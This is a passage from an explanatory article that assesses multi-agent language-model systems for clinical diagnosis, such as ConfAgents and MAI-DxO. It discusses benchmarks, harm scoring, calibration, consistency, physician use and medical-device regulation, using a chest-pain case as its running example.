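| Version | 230 earlier patients | 120 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| One surgeon agent | 0.703 | 0.717 |
| Team | 0.784 | 0.753 |
| One surgeon agent with statistics | 0.813 | 0.788 |
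| Team with statistics | 0.842 | 0.828 |

The team scored higher in all four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the two groups contained only 30 and 19 patients with complications. Adding the statistics raised scores more than using a team did, and a single agent can use them too. With DeepSeek-V3 and the statistics, the team scored slightly lower than the single agent on the later patients. A random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.786 on the earlier patients. When Li and colleagues gave every method only the 15 most useful variables, the random forest scored 0.831 and the best GPT-5 team 0.812.

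The results also show that accuracy can mean little. The best team classified 86.1% of the 230 earlier patients correctly, catching 24 of the 30 complications and raising 26 false alarms. A program that predicted "no complication" for everybody would have been right for 200 patients, or 87.0%, but would have missed all 30 complications.

### When the system has to ask

ConfAgents receives a finished case description, but in an emergency department somebody first has to gather the information that goes into it. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 215 exam cases as conversations. A doctor agent questions a patient agent, requests examination findings and test results from a third agent, and then names the disease.

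GPT-4 diagnosed 25% of the cases correctly with 10 turns of conversation, 38% with 15 and 52% with 20, but accuracy fell to 43% with 30. In a sample of the conversations, GPT-4 obtained 67% of the relevant facts on average, with 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when it was wrong. Across 11 models, a model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its score in conversation.

Missing facts probably explain only part of the drop, because the doctor agent also had to work without a list of answers. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, removing the answer options alone lowered models' scores by about 31 points. AgentClinic also used old models and a single doctor agent, so the experiment can't show whether a team would ask better questions. It does show that an exam score poorly predicts performance when the facts are incomplete. ConfAgents has no way to ask for missing facts.

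Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator, MAI-DxO, can ask for more information about a patient. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The system starts each one with two or three sentences about the patient and must request every further finding. One model plays five fixed roles: it keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, chooses tests, argues against the leading diagnosis, monitors the cost and checks the output. Each role handles part of the reasoning rather than a medical specialty, and the system does not recruit specialists.

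| System (base model o3) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

A single panel produced a statistically significant cost saving, but its gain in accuracy was not significant. The model alone had a very short prompt that did not mention cost, so better instructions might have produced some of the saving without a panel. Several panels together improved accuracy significantly, but they also had several attempts at each case.

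In the comparison with doctors that made headlines, 21 experienced generalists were right 19.9% of the time on the 56 most recent cases, but they worked without search engines, reference sites or colleagues. A later version of the work appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to Park's report for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases, unaided generalists 22%, and doctors with textbooks and internet search 36%. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the group to which the man with chest pain belongs, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. However, Begeek's *DxO* (2026) describes the orchestrator's contribution in emergencies as limited, so much of that 80% may come from the base model.

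All 304 journal patients had a disease that merited publication, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with something serious. The simulation also invented plausible results for tests that the published case didn't mention. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Park reports that the study is under way, while EconoTimes reports that it is planned.

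### The guarantee ends at the gate

The coverage theorem's guarantee applies to the gate's list of diagnoses, but not to the synthesised diagnosis that the main model chooses from that list.

A developer could calibrate the final answer separately:

1. Fix the whole system, including the models, the prompts, the gate and the medical manual.
2. Run it on patients with confirmed diagnoses who played no part in its development, and keep those that the gate sends to the team.
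3. Have the main model finish each case with a probability for every candidate diagnosis, and compute a new threshold from the scores of the true diagnoses.
4. For each new patient who goes to the team, report every diagnosis whose final probability is high enough to meet that threshold.

If new patients sent to the team are exchangeable with the calibration patients, the final list contains their true diagnosis at least 95% of the time. For the man with chest pain, synthesis might give dissection 0.60, embolism 0.30, heart attack 0.07 and pericarditis 0.03. If the new threshold is 0.25, the system reports dissection and embolism, so the doctor knows that the specialists' reports have not settled the diagnosis.

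This procedure produces a reliable list, which may contain more than one diagnosis. It cannot make a single diagnosis right 95% of the time unless synthesis is already that accurate.

ConfAgents currently returns a confidence level of high, medium or low instead of probabilities. A hospital could measure how often high-confidence answers are wrong, but this takes many patients. It needs at least 59 such answers, all correct, to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If 2% of patients with chest pain have a dissection, the same check on dissections alone takes about 2,950 patients, and more if some of the answers come with lower confidence.

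The surgical study provides weak evidence that a team can improve predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Lower scores are better. A single GPT-5 agent without statistics scored 0.125, worse than the 0.113 from giving every patient the average risk of 13%. With statistics, the single agent scored 0.109 and the team 0.088. The team had the lower score in all four comparisons on the earlier patients, perhaps because averaging several estimates moderates extreme ones. But the uncertainty ranges for the GPT-5 single agent and team with statistics overlap, so the improvement could be due to chance.

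### Equal accuracy and unequal harm

Two equally accurate systems can differ in how much harm their errors cause. Suppose each correctly diagnoses 90 of 100 difficult chest-pain cases. The first mistakes nine embolisms for dissections, which a quick scan corrects with little harm, and one dissection for an embolism. The second mistakes one embolism for a dissection and nine dissections for embolisms, so nine patients with a torn aorta may receive blood thinners, which are dangerous for them. If mild harm has a weight of 1 and severe harm a weight of 24, the first system has a harm score of 9 + 24 = 33 and the second 1 + 216 = 217.

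These weights come from Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 written consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take for these patients. Three physicians rated each action for benefit and harm. The benchmark counts both harmful recommendations and failures to recommend something important.

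The share of cases with an error that could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical search tools. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. These figures describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly, not actual injuries to patients, and the automatic grader often counted an implied action as missing. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Multiple-choice exam questions don't measure these omissions, because a system that chooses "embolism" gets full marks whether or not it also advises ruling out a dissection before anyone gives blood thinners.

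Wu and colleagues also tested teams, made up of reviewers rather than recruited specialists. A model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or an integrator combined several independent answers, which resembles synthesis. Teams did not always do better than the best single model, and the gains depended on having a strong model in the final position. Scores were 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. ConfAgents lacks this advantage because the same base model writes the first diagnosis, the specialist reports and the synthesis.

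Nobody has published a comparable harm count for ConfAgents. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) offers a suitable design. It compares 12 single models with three councils of four models on 100 eye cases and measures correct diagnosis and harm as separate main outcomes. Asking a language model to rate harm on a general scale would probably not be enough. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed at only 0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement. The grader in NOHARM did much better. It agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another, because it only had to match advice to actions that physicians had already rated.

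### Repeated and reworded cases

Zhao and colleagues report a spread of about three to five points for most of their accuracy figures. They calculated it by resampling the test questions, not by rerunning the system. It therefore measures how much the score depends on the choice of questions, but not whether the same patient would get the same diagnosis twice. The gate, the specialists' searches and the synthesis can all vary between runs.

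The surgical team's estimates varied little between runs. Li and colleagues ran each of 50 patients' cases five times. With the team and the statistics, the highest and lowest estimates for a patient differed by 0.036 on average. A patient close to the alarm threshold could still get a warning on one run and none on the next.

Rewording a case is a harder test of consistency than repeating it word for word. For each of their 100 cases, Wu and colleagues had specialists approve ten changes that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. All the models did worse on the changed cases. A system that always gives the same advice for identical text may therefore still give different advice if another nurse writes the note.

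Repeated runs can also filter out harmful advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models after a clinician had suggested a harmful next step. For 10 of them, no potentially fatal suggestion recurred consistently across runs, so keeping only the advice that appeared in most runs would have removed every such suggestion. ConfAgents could repeat its synthesis and filter the results in the same way. Before anyone gives blood thinners, however, a single dissenting run should be enough to prompt a scan, as should a single vote for dissection.

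### What doctors do with the answer

ConfAgents' human evaluation measured preference. In a blind comparison with three other teams, students chose its answers 95.5% of the time, and nine of the 14 chose them on all 16 questions. At the accuracy Zhao and colleagues report, ConfAgents would get about four or five of 16 such questions wrong. Unless it happened to get all 16 right, those nine students preferred some wrong answers. Their choices may still have been reasonable, since the other three teams may have been wrong too. But the evaluation did not test whether an answer was safe to act on, and none of the participants was treating a patient.

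A written explanation helps a doctor only if the doctor can check what it is based on. In the surgical study, the prediction was an average of three numbers and did not come from the supervisor agent's summary. When the prompt included the hospital's statistics, the summaries more often mentioned the variables that were significant in those statistics. A doctor could confirm the patient's lactate level in the notes and still not know whether a risk estimate of 30% was sound. The gap in ConfAgents is different, because where citations are missing, a doctor cannot check the sources.

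The best evidence on how doctors use such advice comes from a randomised study within the NOHARM project. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for six cases, two without AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used the chat exchanged only 1.8 messages per case on average and left out many of the model's appropriate recommendations. Their plans scored lower than those of leading models working alone. If the physicians had added everything the model suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both what they actually wrote and the model's own advice.

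The physicians had one assistant, so the study does not show how they would respond to a unanimous panel. Unanimity might persuade them to accept good advice they would otherwise ignore, but it might also persuade them to accept wrong advice. To measure this, researchers could present the same wrong diagnosis to physicians as either one model's opinion or the shared conclusion of three specialist models, and compare how often they accept it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that clinicians treat unanimous AI advice as a preliminary hypothesis and that systems show them any dissent. They base this on their audit of how agents reach agreement, not on a trial with doctors.

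### When a person takes over

Zhao and colleagues describe ConfAgents as a research tool not meant for direct clinical use, and they leave transferring uncertain cases to a clinician for future work. The gate makes such a transfer easy to add, but the transfer would miss cases where the main model is confidently wrong. A hospital would also need doctors to review a random sample of the answers that the main model gave alone.

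For the man with chest pain, when the system alerts a doctor matters as much as the rule that triggers the alert. The gate flags both embolism and dissection as plausible before any specialist starts work. The system could alert a doctor then and suggest a scan while the specialists write their reports. It should alert the doctor again if the final list still includes dissection or if synthesis reverses the first diagnosis.

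Some hospitals keep a human team and use software to prepare its meetings. According to Microsoft, Stanford Medicine sees 4,000 tumour board patients a year, and its clinicians already use summaries written by a language model in these meetings. Stanford was also exploring an orchestrator that coordinates several agents for tasks such as finding clinical trials and treatment guidelines. Microsoft sells the technology, and its statement includes no results for patients. The doctors still put the information together themselves, but a summary that omits a finding can mislead them.

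In the United States, regulation also depends partly on whether a doctor can check the software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from medical-device regulation if it supports a health professional, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A text-only team with well-sourced reports might qualify, but a team with a model that reads heart tracings would not. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent exemption. It places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that helps a doctor choose between embolism and dissection would probably be in class III. An independent body must assess products in these classes before the manufacturer can sell them.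 The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI that needs this assessment as high-risk and requires logging and human oversight.
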